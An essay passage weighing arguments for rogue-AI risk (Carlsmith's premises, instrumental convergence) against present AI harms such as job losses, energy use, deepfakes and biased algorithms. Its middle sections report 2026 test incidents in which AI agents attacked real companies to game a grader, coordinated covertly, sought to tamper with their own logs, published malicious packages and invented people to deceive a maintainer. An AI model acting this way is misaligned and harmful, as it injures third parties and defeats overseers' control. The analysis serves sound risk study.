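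Anthropic has since rerun parts of each incident with the evidence changed. If a model acted as it did because it believed it was in a simulation, evidence against the simulation should have stopped it. Claude Mythos 5, which had published a booby-trapped software package, mostly carried on. Hints that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the same model, shown the same computer output without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let the task continue.

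Two other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An unnamed research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. Its decision to stop may have been luck, since it kept going in most reruns.

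The Opus 4.7 case is therefore fairly close to a misunderstanding, while Mythos 5 pursued its flag in a way that harmed strangers and that nobody had approved. Intended aims have to include the limits that operators take for granted, even though the instructions here never said which systems were off limits. Otherwise a system with a badly worded instruction would count as obedient whatever it did.

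None of the models fits the other half of the definition well. Each worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything or to evade oversight. Nobody tried to stop them because nobody had noticed, so the incidents are little evidence of whether stopping them would have been hard. It seems fair to describe Mythos 5 as "misaligned and reckless", but slightly exaggerated to call it "rogue".

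### Why a capable system might go rogue

The argument that AI will go rogue starts from the difficulty of specifying goals. Developers train a system by rewarding something they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, rejects the argument as a whole but collects good examples of this problem. An agent rewarded for having few dry tomato plants in view put a bucket over its head. Even a correct reward can teach the wrong aim. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys as well, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may not notice such an error until the system is in a new setting, because they cannot yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings.

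The step from odd aims to dangerous ones relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals give a system reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. In the standard statement of the thesis, from 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom held that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A system that runs a hospital and one that designs bridges may share no goals, but both would do better with more computing power and worse if someone switched them off.

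Alexander Turner and colleagues formalised part of this argument in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent will end up in one of four states: switched off, or one of three that it can reach only by staying on. There are 24 ways to rank these states from best to worst, and "switched off" comes first in 6 of them. In the other 18, an agent that cares only about where it ends up will avoid the off switch. With *n* states that require staying on, shutdown comes first in only one out of every *n* + 1 rankings, so the share of goals that favour being off shrinks as the number of those states grows.

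Turner and colleagues proved something much more general. They define an agent's power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards if it acts as well as possible. E is the average over the goals the agent might have, and γ, between 0 and 1, is its patience. The formula subtracts the present reward because power concerns the future, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite when the agent is very patient. Roughly, the theorem is that a state that keeps open all the options of another, and perhaps more, gives at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards, and shutdown keeps almost no options open.

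If this carries over to real systems, it gives them a reason to resist correction. Retraining or shutdown would usually defeat a system's current aim, so a system with a bad aim is more likely to achieve it by preventing both, or by behaving well until it can prevent them. That matters only if the system can outmanoeuvre the people in charge. Superintelligence would be one way to do that, but Cappelen and colleagues point out that large numbers might be enough. Millions of AIs of roughly human ability could overpower people if they controlled much of the economy and much of the weaponry.

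### Carlsmith's calculation

In 2021 Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier premises were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: building powerful AI systems that plan and act becomes feasible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
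| Alignment difficulty: aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking: some misaligned systems seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until all of humanity has lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith used "high-impact" to mean more than a trillion dollars of damage, so even the fourth premise describes a disaster larger than almost any in peacetime.

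Because the numbers multiply, a change in one premise changes the result in proportion:

| Change to a single premise | Result |
|---|---|
| Possibility from 65% to 80% | 6.3% |
| Alignment difficulty from 40% to 10% | 1.3% |
| Alignment difficulty from 40% to 80% | 10.3% |
| Disempowerment from 40% to 5% | 0.6% |
| Catastrophe from 95% to 50% | 2.7% |

A sceptic can bring the total close to zero by giving just one premise a very low probability. Someone more worried than Carlsmith has to disagree with him about several premises, because being certain of any single one would not take the total above 13%. Faster progress therefore does not add much by itself. The shift in forecasts since 2021 might justify a higher figure for possibility, but that premise was already at 65% and has little room to rise.

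In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Doubling either of the 40% figures would be enough to do that. Smaller increases to three figures would also be enough. For example, raising possibility to 85%, alignment difficulty to 55% and disempowerment to 50% gives a product of 11.5%.

The method is biased in the sceptic's favour. People hesitate to put 95% on anything, and multiplying several cautious answers gives a small number whatever the truth is. Six answers of 80% give 26%, and a seventh would lower it to 21%. The result will also tend to be too low if someone estimates each premise without assuming the earlier ones are true, because if alignment is very hard, oversight probably fails too.

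### Objections, premise by premise

Anyone who expects humanity to survive must expect at least one premise to fail. Cappelen and colleagues sort the possibilities into four survival stories: a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard; a cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research; alignment, where powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying people; and oversight, where people reliably find and disable systems without such goals.

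**Possibility.** The technical plateau is an objection to the first premise. One version holds that superintelligence makes no sense, because intelligence is a bundle of abilities with no single scale on which a machine could outrank everybody. Cappelen and colleagues reply with Bostrom's example of a mind that has ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster, and with the point about numbers. Another version holds that larger language models will never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues answer that this may be a good objection for the next few decades but a weak one for the next few thousand years, the period they consider. Carlsmith's argument covers only the years up to 2070, so the objection weakens it more than theirs.

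A ban would have to overcome the second premise, because the incentives to build AI would remain. Cappelen and colleagues argue that people would have to agree that AI is a threat, that many companies and governments would still profit from building it, and that each would fear that its rivals were continuing. They also find it hard to say what a ban should cover. A ban that began just short of AGI would have a fuzzy boundary, while a clear ban, such as one on all machine learning, would outlaw many things people like. The treaties on chemical weapons and the taboo on human cloning are precedents, but neither technology was expected to be nearly as profitable.

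**Alignment difficulty.** Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is very likely, but he thinks this proves almost nothing, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or cares so much about something else that it would accept disempowerment to achieve it. The standard examples involve very simple agents, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much from them about systems trained on most of what people have written. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that sets out to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already well behind the best, and it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

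This is a good reply to Russell's story, which does seem to assume a machine with no common sense. It is a weaker reply to the premise, because a model, like a person, can know that an act is wrong and still do it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has since found this happening. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated one of the institute's own test scenarios and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Thorstad's paper came out in June, before any of these cases were public.

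**Power-seeking.** Thorstad's main target is the step from instrumental convergence to a takeover, which he divides into three claims of increasing strength:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- They will pursue it to a degree that, if they succeed, permanently disempowers humanity.

Arguments for the thesis mostly support the weakest claim, but the conclusion needs the strongest. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and fear of failure is only part of the reason.

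He thinks the theorems do not show that a system that stays on would also take over, since it could keep its options open in order to save the whales. He also imagines replacing the single "off" state with a huge network of harmless internal states, in which the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals would now favour entering the network. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see that the sheep are all much alike, then counting states was never a good guide to what an agent would do. A real agent also acts on the values it has, regardless of what it would do if they were shuffled.

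The puzzle is a serious problem for anyone who treats the theorem as a prediction, because developers do not choose goals at random, and what a system values depends on how they trained it. But Carlsmith's premise is weaker than the claim Thorstad attacks. It requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways, and where companies run millions of copies of many models, a small minority could be enough. The bank example also assumes a person with sound scruples, and whether an AI would have them is in doubt. Thorstad is right that the strong claim lacks a proof. A probability of 65% needs only evidence about how trained systems behave, and until 2026 there was little such evidence from outside the laboratory.

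**Disempowerment.** The fifth premise fails if people can catch and stop bad systems in time. Cappelen and colleagues answer that more powerful systems need more reliable safeguards, and that there are limits to how reliable safeguards can be. How worrying this is should depend on the length of time considered. If oversight has a 1% chance of failing disastrously in any year, it has a 64% chance of lasting the 44 years from 2026 to 2070 and practically no chance of lasting a thousand. Some critics also expect people to have several separate opportunities to step in before a takeover is complete, which would lower the yearly risk.

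**Catastrophe.** Gary Marcus points out that an AI takeover would not entail extinction, because machines that ran the world might have no reason to kill everyone in it. Estimates of extinction, such as Hubinger's, should therefore be lower than estimates of takeover. Marcus's point affects Carlsmith's 95% less, because an existential catastrophe need not involve any deaths.

Cappelen and colleagues distinguish four outcomes that people tend to confuse: extinction, a population collapse lasting thousands of years, a loss of autonomy, and a loss of political control that leaves people considerable freedom in their private lives. They count only the first three as failures to survive. A reader who thinks machine rule would probably take the fourth, milder form and be bearable could reasonably put the final premise at 50%.

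Cappelen and colleagues also multiply probabilities, since humanity is lost only if all four stories fail. If each story has an even chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the risk is one in sixteen, or about 6%. Someone who gives all four the same odds must be at least 68% sure of each to get the risk below 1%. Cappelen and colleagues think that ruling out any significant risk takes an unreasonable degree of confidence. That seems right for a risk of one in ten thousand, which requires being 90% sure of each story, but a risk of about 1% requires only moderate optimism.

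### What agents did in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, evidence about rogue behaviour came mostly from experiments designed to provoke it. Then several companies and one government institute reported that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during tests.

The largest case began at OpenAI in July. The company was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them set up an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI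 did not plan to release, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The agents did all this to get a better test score. Many of them had tasks that they could not solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to cheat, but believed that an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

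The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Some refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical", but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined it. At least a fifth of those the investigators studied also showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. The agents' target was the grader, and Greenblatt, of the research organisation Redwood Research, adds that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans (Greenblatt 2026).

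OpenAI's choices contributed a good deal. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Training had rewarded some similarly elaborate cheating. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant, and testing resumed. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning on these tests. It says the current version of that monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. The company nonetheless treated the affair as more than a security lapse, calling it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. In late August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) was still on hold.

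The outside investigation had limits too. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded what the agents did in training before the incident, what they did inside OpenAI's systems afterwards, and whether they would have done anything worse. The three investigators had six days at the company and far more material than they could read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do most of the reading. They could not rule out that the model had misled them.

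Futrelle lists further incidents involving OpenAI's agents, including attacks on a German wiki and on RubyGems, a widely used code library. Outside researchers counted about 2,000 malicious packages in the RubyGems case, while OpenAI insisted that the agents' actions had been benign.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, then a fourth from January that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious. All four incidents occurred in exercises from the same outside firm and involved the same error about internet access. Mythos 5's package reached 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. The two victims Anthropic had contacted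 by the end of July had not noticed anything.

Anthropic ultimately concluded that the incidents were serious but did not show a new kind of misalignment, because each model was pursuing only the task it had been given. It also rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that their surroundings were simulated, so nobody knows how often they would do the same to a real target.

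Meta disclosed that one of its agents had hacked another company. Google confirmed in September that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. *The Indian Express* described this as the first known breakout by Google's AI. Neither case is as well documented as those at OpenAI and Anthropic.

The UK AI Security Institute's case involved few agents but came closest to the popular idea of a scheming machine. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone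 publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The institute had deliberately turned on internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, both normal steps in such tests. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But some agents did the same things when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. The institute asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", and also said it had never seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

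Its October follow-up, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), treats the model's conduct and the weak containment as separate problems. In simulated replays of the scenario, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model writes that it thinks everything is simulated, because otherwise that claim could excuse almost anything a model did in a test.

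### How far the incidents support the argument

Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the three investigators at OpenAI, expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, and was alarmed by what she found. She wrote, in a passage Futrelle quotes, that compared with earlier cases the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how far the attack had gone towards a takeover, not how likely a takeover is. She was comparing it with the cheating that researchers had seen six months before, when single agents altered a test or peeked at an answer. She thinks another jump of that size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceit could lead agents to try to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, and she expects them to be capable of this within about six months. They might then recruit newer models while the company kept handing them more of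 its work, until they controlled how it built later systems.

Others drew milder conclusions. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, saw the Hugging Face case as more about containment than about an attacker, and argued that the long-established basics of cybersecurity still decide how such cases end. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) passed on Martin Alderson's point that Hugging Face runs other people's models and code by design, which gives an intruder unusually many ways in. Both wrote in July, before the public knew that hundreds of agents had worked together, but neither point depends on the number of agents. Sophos sells security products, so it has some interest in McKerchar's conclusion. However, OpenAI's finding that its normal product setup can make such behaviour more than a hundred times rarer also supports him.

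Containment explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it when many of them had written that this was out of bounds. On that question, Cotra has the stronger argument. Her forecast depends on agents taking as much trouble to deceive their overseers as they took to deceive a grader. The evidence doesn't show that they would, though she thinks they easily could have. The UK case gives some support, because an agent deceived a person at length, but that person was a stranger in its way rather than someone supervising it.

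The incidents bear most directly on alignment difficulty and power-seeking. Two leading companies that both work hard on alignment had trained models that attacked strangers to pass a test, and Anthropic had put some of them on sale without noticing the problem. OpenAI's account also describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access, credentials and information because these would be useful to the group. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it answers part of Thorstad's challenge, since these trained systems did pursue a kind of power. But they sought only as much of it as a test score seemed to require. Nothing in the records suggests that they aimed to disempower anyone, and the damage was far below Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

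The evidence on disempowerment is mixed. At the UK institute, staff contained everything within about an hour of discovering it, although the agents had been active for three days. At OpenAI, agents worked from 8 to 19 July before an alert led anyone to intervene. People could stop these systems once they looked, which counts against the premise, but the systems were much weaker than the ones the premise describes and were mostly not trying to hide. The incidents provide no evidence about whether a loss of power would be a catastrophe, and little about the incentives to build such systems, beyond showing that a bad enough scare can make a company delay a training run.

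Someone who started with Carlsmith's 2021 figures might now raise alignment difficulty from 40% to 60% and power-seeking from 65% to 80%, which would raise the total from 5% to 9.5%. If they also changed disempowerment from 40% to 10%, the total would be 2.4%, and if they changed it to 80%, the total would be 19%. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened in 2026 and still differ by a factor of eight because they disagree about whether people could stop a much more capable system that was trying not to be caught.

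## What counts as a present effect of AI

Critics who call the fear of rogue AI a distraction differ on what it distracts from. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, writes of "already known harms" and points to data centres and AI in war. Mollick talks mostly about jobs. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) adds students who no longer write their own essays. Other critics list discrimination, sexual deepfakes and chatbots that act as children's friends. Some of these effects are harmful beyond serious dispute, but it is unclear whether others do any harm, and one or two may be benefits.

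### Jobs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the more than 1.5 million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month.

The count of job cuts blamed on AI could be too high or too low. It misses companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It also relies on the reasons employers give, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to falling sales. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 and for only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers can't have fallen thirtyfold in five months, so much of the drop probably reflects what companies chose to say.

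The same note from Goldman puts construction jobs tied to data centres 319,000 above trend since 2022. Subtracting the earlier figure from this one doesn't show that AI has created 111,000 jobs, because the two measure different things. The earlier figure adds up announcements, while this one estimates how far one kind of building work has outgrown the rest, and that work ends when the building is finished. The construction jobs are also little help to a graphic designer who has lost her job. As of June, Goldman's model estimated that AI was removing about 11,000 jobs a month, on balance, from the industries it affects.

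Better evidence of harm comes from young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of Americans up to June 2026. It found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. The 19% is a gap between the two groups, not the share of young workers who were sacked. If employment in both groups started at 100 and rose to 110 in the less exposed group, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. Most of the gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, which a count of layoffs misses. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

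Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal. The divergence began partly before generative AI, shrinks when they control for education, and is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Fairlie and Wu (2026) used one of those national surveys in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They found that recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 was not significantly higher than in earlier summers, and had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included graduates who wanted work but were not searching for it.

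Both findings can be true. Someone who would have become a programmer may be working in a shop instead, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. So there is decent evidence to suspect that AI has made it harder for young people to enter some occupations, but no good evidence yet of mass displacement.

### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The IEA expects their use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. In November it again warned of a doubling, in a report covered by Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

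Not all of this electricity goes to AI, since data centres also store photographs and stream films. The agency expects the centres devoted to AI to triple their use by 2030, which means two-thirds of their use that year would be growth from today's level. If that happens and the other centres' use doesn't fall, AI's centres account for no more than about 230 of the 485 terawatt-hours used today.

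A single question to a chatbot uses very little energy. The IEA calculates that replacing every ordinary internet search with a simple AI query would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. The energy needed for a given task has also been falling at least tenfold each year. But a video or a long job for an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer, and people are asking for more of both. Emissions from data centres should reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2% of the electricity sector's total. These emissions matter, but they are modest compared with what public debate sometimes suggests.

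Whether data centres raise other people's bills is disputed. EPRI (2026), a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, found that they modestly lowered average US retail rates between 2015 and 2024. Doubling data centre capacity cut residential prices by roughly 4%, probably because a large, steady customer shares the grid's fixed costs. But IEEFA, an energy think tank, cites the independent monitor of PJM, the grid region that includes New Jersey, Ohio and Washington, D.C. The monitor blamed data centres for 63% of the price rise in PJM's 2025/26 auction, which pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. This will cost customers $9.3 billion. The average household served by one Washington, D.C. utility began paying $21 more a month in June 2025.

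The findings conflict partly because EPRI's data end in 2024, before the higher auction price reached anyone's bill, and partly because RAP, which advises regulators on energy policy, limits its claim of "strong evidence" for rising household costs to PJM. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared ZIP codes that had gained a data centre with others where bills had previously been similar, and found an increase of only about $0.90 a month, which was not statistically significant. This result doesn't support EPRI, because the comparison can't detect a price that everyone in the region pays. The harm seems well supported in PJM but unproven for the United States as a whole.

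AI may also save energy. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 3% of the world's final energy consumption by 2035 if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That would be a large benefit, but it is a forecast, so it shouldn't count as a present effect if forecast harms don't.

### Deepfakes, biased decisions and companions

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of harm. Someone uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into pornography, and the victim suffers whether or not viewers believe the picture is real. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace reported that 96% of the deepfake videos it found online were nonconsensual pornography. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, about one in seventeen young Americans said someone had made such an image of them.

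The total is much harder to establish. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days around New Year 2026, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The estimate isn't a count of victims, because it didn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones, but it does show how quickly a single product can increase the supply of such images.

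Researchers can often prove that a particular automated system discriminates, but not how common such discrimination is. Amazon built the most famous biased hiring tool in the 2010s and then abandoned it. Amazon had trained it on ten years of mostly male applications, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". But Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so it may not have kept anyone from getting a job.

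A less famous case in health care is much stronger evidence of harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals were using to choose patients for extra care. It used a patient's predicted cost as a measure of illness. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from about 18% to 47%. The best argument for such systems is that researchers can find a fault and test a repair, as they did here. That would be much harder with the private judgement of several thousand doctors. Human employers and doctors discriminate too, so whether a tool is worse than the people it replaced has to be measured case by case.

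Children's use of AI companions is common, but its effects are mostly unknown. Common Sense Media, which advises parents about technology, found in 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had tried one. This figure measures use, though campaigners sometimes quote it as if it measured harm. There have been terrible individual cases. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of its characters. The company later stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats and settled the case, so no court decided what part the chatbot had played in his death.

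A four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, with nearly a thousand adults, found that people who chatted more with a chatbot were lonelier at the end. But the participants chose how much to chat, and lonely people may have chosen to chat more. Other experiments have found that a conversation with an AI companion relieves loneliness for a while. Chatbots very plausibly harm some children, but research has not shown a net effect, good or bad, on children in general.

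### Police and armies

Face recognition has led American police to arrest the wrong person in at least eight known cases. The true number is probably higher, since police don't always disclose that they used it. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many of the algorithms it tested were 10 to 100 times more likely to confuse two Asian or African American people than two white people. Better algorithms reduce this problem but don't solve every problem with surveillance. In China's Xinjiang region, according to Human Rights Watch, police used a system that combined many kinds of personal data to pick out people for investigation. Making that system more accurate would have helped the police without helping the people it watched.

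The worst harms on any of these lists are in war, and they are among the hardest to attribute to AI. Jacobin cites a Bloomberg investigation of a US strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Military staff had reportedly cut the work of choosing targets from hours to minutes by feeding intelligence into Maven, an AI tool from the company Palantir, and had wrongly assumed that it would catch errors. It is hard to know whether officers working by hand from the same intelligence would have spared the school. In Gaza, +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds approving each target marked by a system called Lavender, although they knew it was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists.

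Jacobin's article argues against worrying about hypothetical catastrophes, but it opens with an example of one. In spring 2026 a US analyst used a chatbot to report on the cargo of a Chinese ship, and the chatbot falsely reported that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had already taken off when officials checked the report and called off the plan to board the ship. CNN's source said that AI had "almost started a war". Nobody was hurt, so the case matters only because of what might have followed, which Jacobin takes to include nuclear war.

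### Four scales in place of one line

Arguments of this kind go wrong partly because "present" and "future" each stand for several things at once. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, made this case about the labels "near-term" and "long-term". When they compared published definitions, they found some that defined "near-term" by when a problem arises and "long-term" by how advanced the AI is. They separate four dimensions:

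- **Capabilities:** does the problem come from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones?
- **Impacts:** do the effects on society come immediately or much later?
- **Certainty:** how well do people understand the problem, and how speculative is it?
- **Extremity:** how large is the harm?

Each dimension is a spectrum, and a problem can sit at the near end of one and the far end of another. For example, a current algorithm might entrench an inequality for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected such cases because neither camp regarded them as its own. The dimensions are not fully independent, since looking for the largest harms usually means accepting more speculation.

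Confusing how extreme an effect would be with how soon it would come also makes people answer arguments that nobody has made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's claim that superintelligence could threaten humanity's existence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superintelligence soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

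Three cases show how much the results can differ from scale to scale. The last row of the table adds, for comparison, the catastrophe that people in AI safety fear most.

| Case | Capability | Timing of the effect | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Existing, often quite simple | Now, though a lost job can lower earnings for decades | High for tools that researchers have tested, low for the total | Serious for the applicant, limited for society |
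| Mass unemployment in ten years | Today's systems used more widely, or much better ones | Over the next decade | Disputed | Very large, but probably reversible |
| An agent that breaks into a company today | Among the best that exist | Now | High | Small so far |
| A takeover by rogue AI | Well beyond today's | Unknown | Disputed | Existential |

Of the three, only the hiring tool fits the usual picture of a present harm reasonably well. Even in that case, researchers can be highly certain about one tool and still know almost nothing about the labour market as a whole.

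Unemployment falls in the middle of nearly every scale of AI's effects. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a forecast that up to 9% of workers could lose their positions during the transition to AI, or about 15 million Americans over a decade. The forecast assumes that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%, which would not require AGI. Spread evenly, the losses would be 125,000 people a month, more than ten times Goldman's estimate of the current net loss, though the 125,000 ignores any jobs those people find afterwards. Goldman expects the losses to be uneven. In past decades companies mostly automated during recessions, so the small current loss is weaker evidence about the next downturn than it seems. The result would be mass unemployment if most of the 15 million lost their jobs within a year or two, but not if they lost them gradually and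 found others.

The break-in is the hardest case to fit into the usual division between present and future harms. Agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, so the harm is present and certain. But the people who study it most closely work in AI safety, and they care about it mainly as a sign of what stronger systems might do.

### The contrast that survives

Sorting effects by whether they have already happened is clear, but it doesn't separate the two camps. It counts the break-ins as present harms and much of what critics worry about as future ones, including most of the job losses and the growth in electricity use up to 2030. In his interview with Mills, Mollick describes his more immediate worries as things that are "already going to happen", which is still a forecast, even if a confident one.

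Certainty is a worse way to define present effects. Lennard's phrase "already known harms" fits deepfakes, wrongful arrests and the break-ins, but researchers still disagree about whether data centres raise electricity bills outside PJM or whether AI companions harm most children. Putting known harms first would therefore mean dropping part of the critics' list and adding the break-ins from the other side's.

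Dividing AI systems by capability, into those people use now and much more advanced ones, is workable if everyone accepts a blurred boundary that moves with each new model. It is better to divide harms by how extreme they are, because harms a society can recover from are very different from those it can't, even if some ordinary harms might in time add up to an irrecoverable one.

The distraction claim therefore has to compare opposite ends of the scales. At one end, systems already in use are hurting particular people, as with deepfakes, a discriminatory algorithm or a false match that leads to an arrest. At the other, a system much more capable than today's might kill everyone or permanently take control. It makes sense to ask whether concern about the second reduces what people do about the first, but much less sense to ask whether "the future" is crowding out "the present", because too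 many cases belong to both. A newspaper's report on the Hugging Face attack, for instance, covers a present harm, and a critic who counts it as doom-mongering will overestimate the distraction.

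## What it means for one concern to distract from another

Fear of rogue AGI distracts from present harms if people do less about those harms than they would have done without the fear. This displacement is hard to observe because it depends on what people would have done otherwise.

Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles on discriminatory algorithms in the year before extinction became a common topic, and 150 in the year after. The distraction claim could still be true. If the number would have risen to 200 without the fear, then the fear prevented 50 articles, but if it would have risen to only 120, the fear led to 30 extra. This problem arises in practice because ChatGPT made people more interested in nearly every question about AI, so both concerns would probably have grown after 2022 even if one was holding the other back. A fall would be equally inconclusive, since editors also drop subjects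 when they lose interest in them.

Thinking a topic is worthless also doesn't show that it distracts from another. Someone who agrees with Ball that talk of extinction is a fantasy will regard every hour spent on it as wasted, but that hour might not otherwise have gone to AI's present effects. A person who watches a documentary about rogue AI instead of football hasn't taken any time from the campaign against deepfakes.

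### What the critics think is lost

The mildest version of the claim concerns what the public worries about. Mollick told Mills in November 2026 that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but that if the panic about AI turns into "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else. He wants a policy that encourages employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and more thought about schools, which he believes AI is damaging even though it could become a tutor for everyone.

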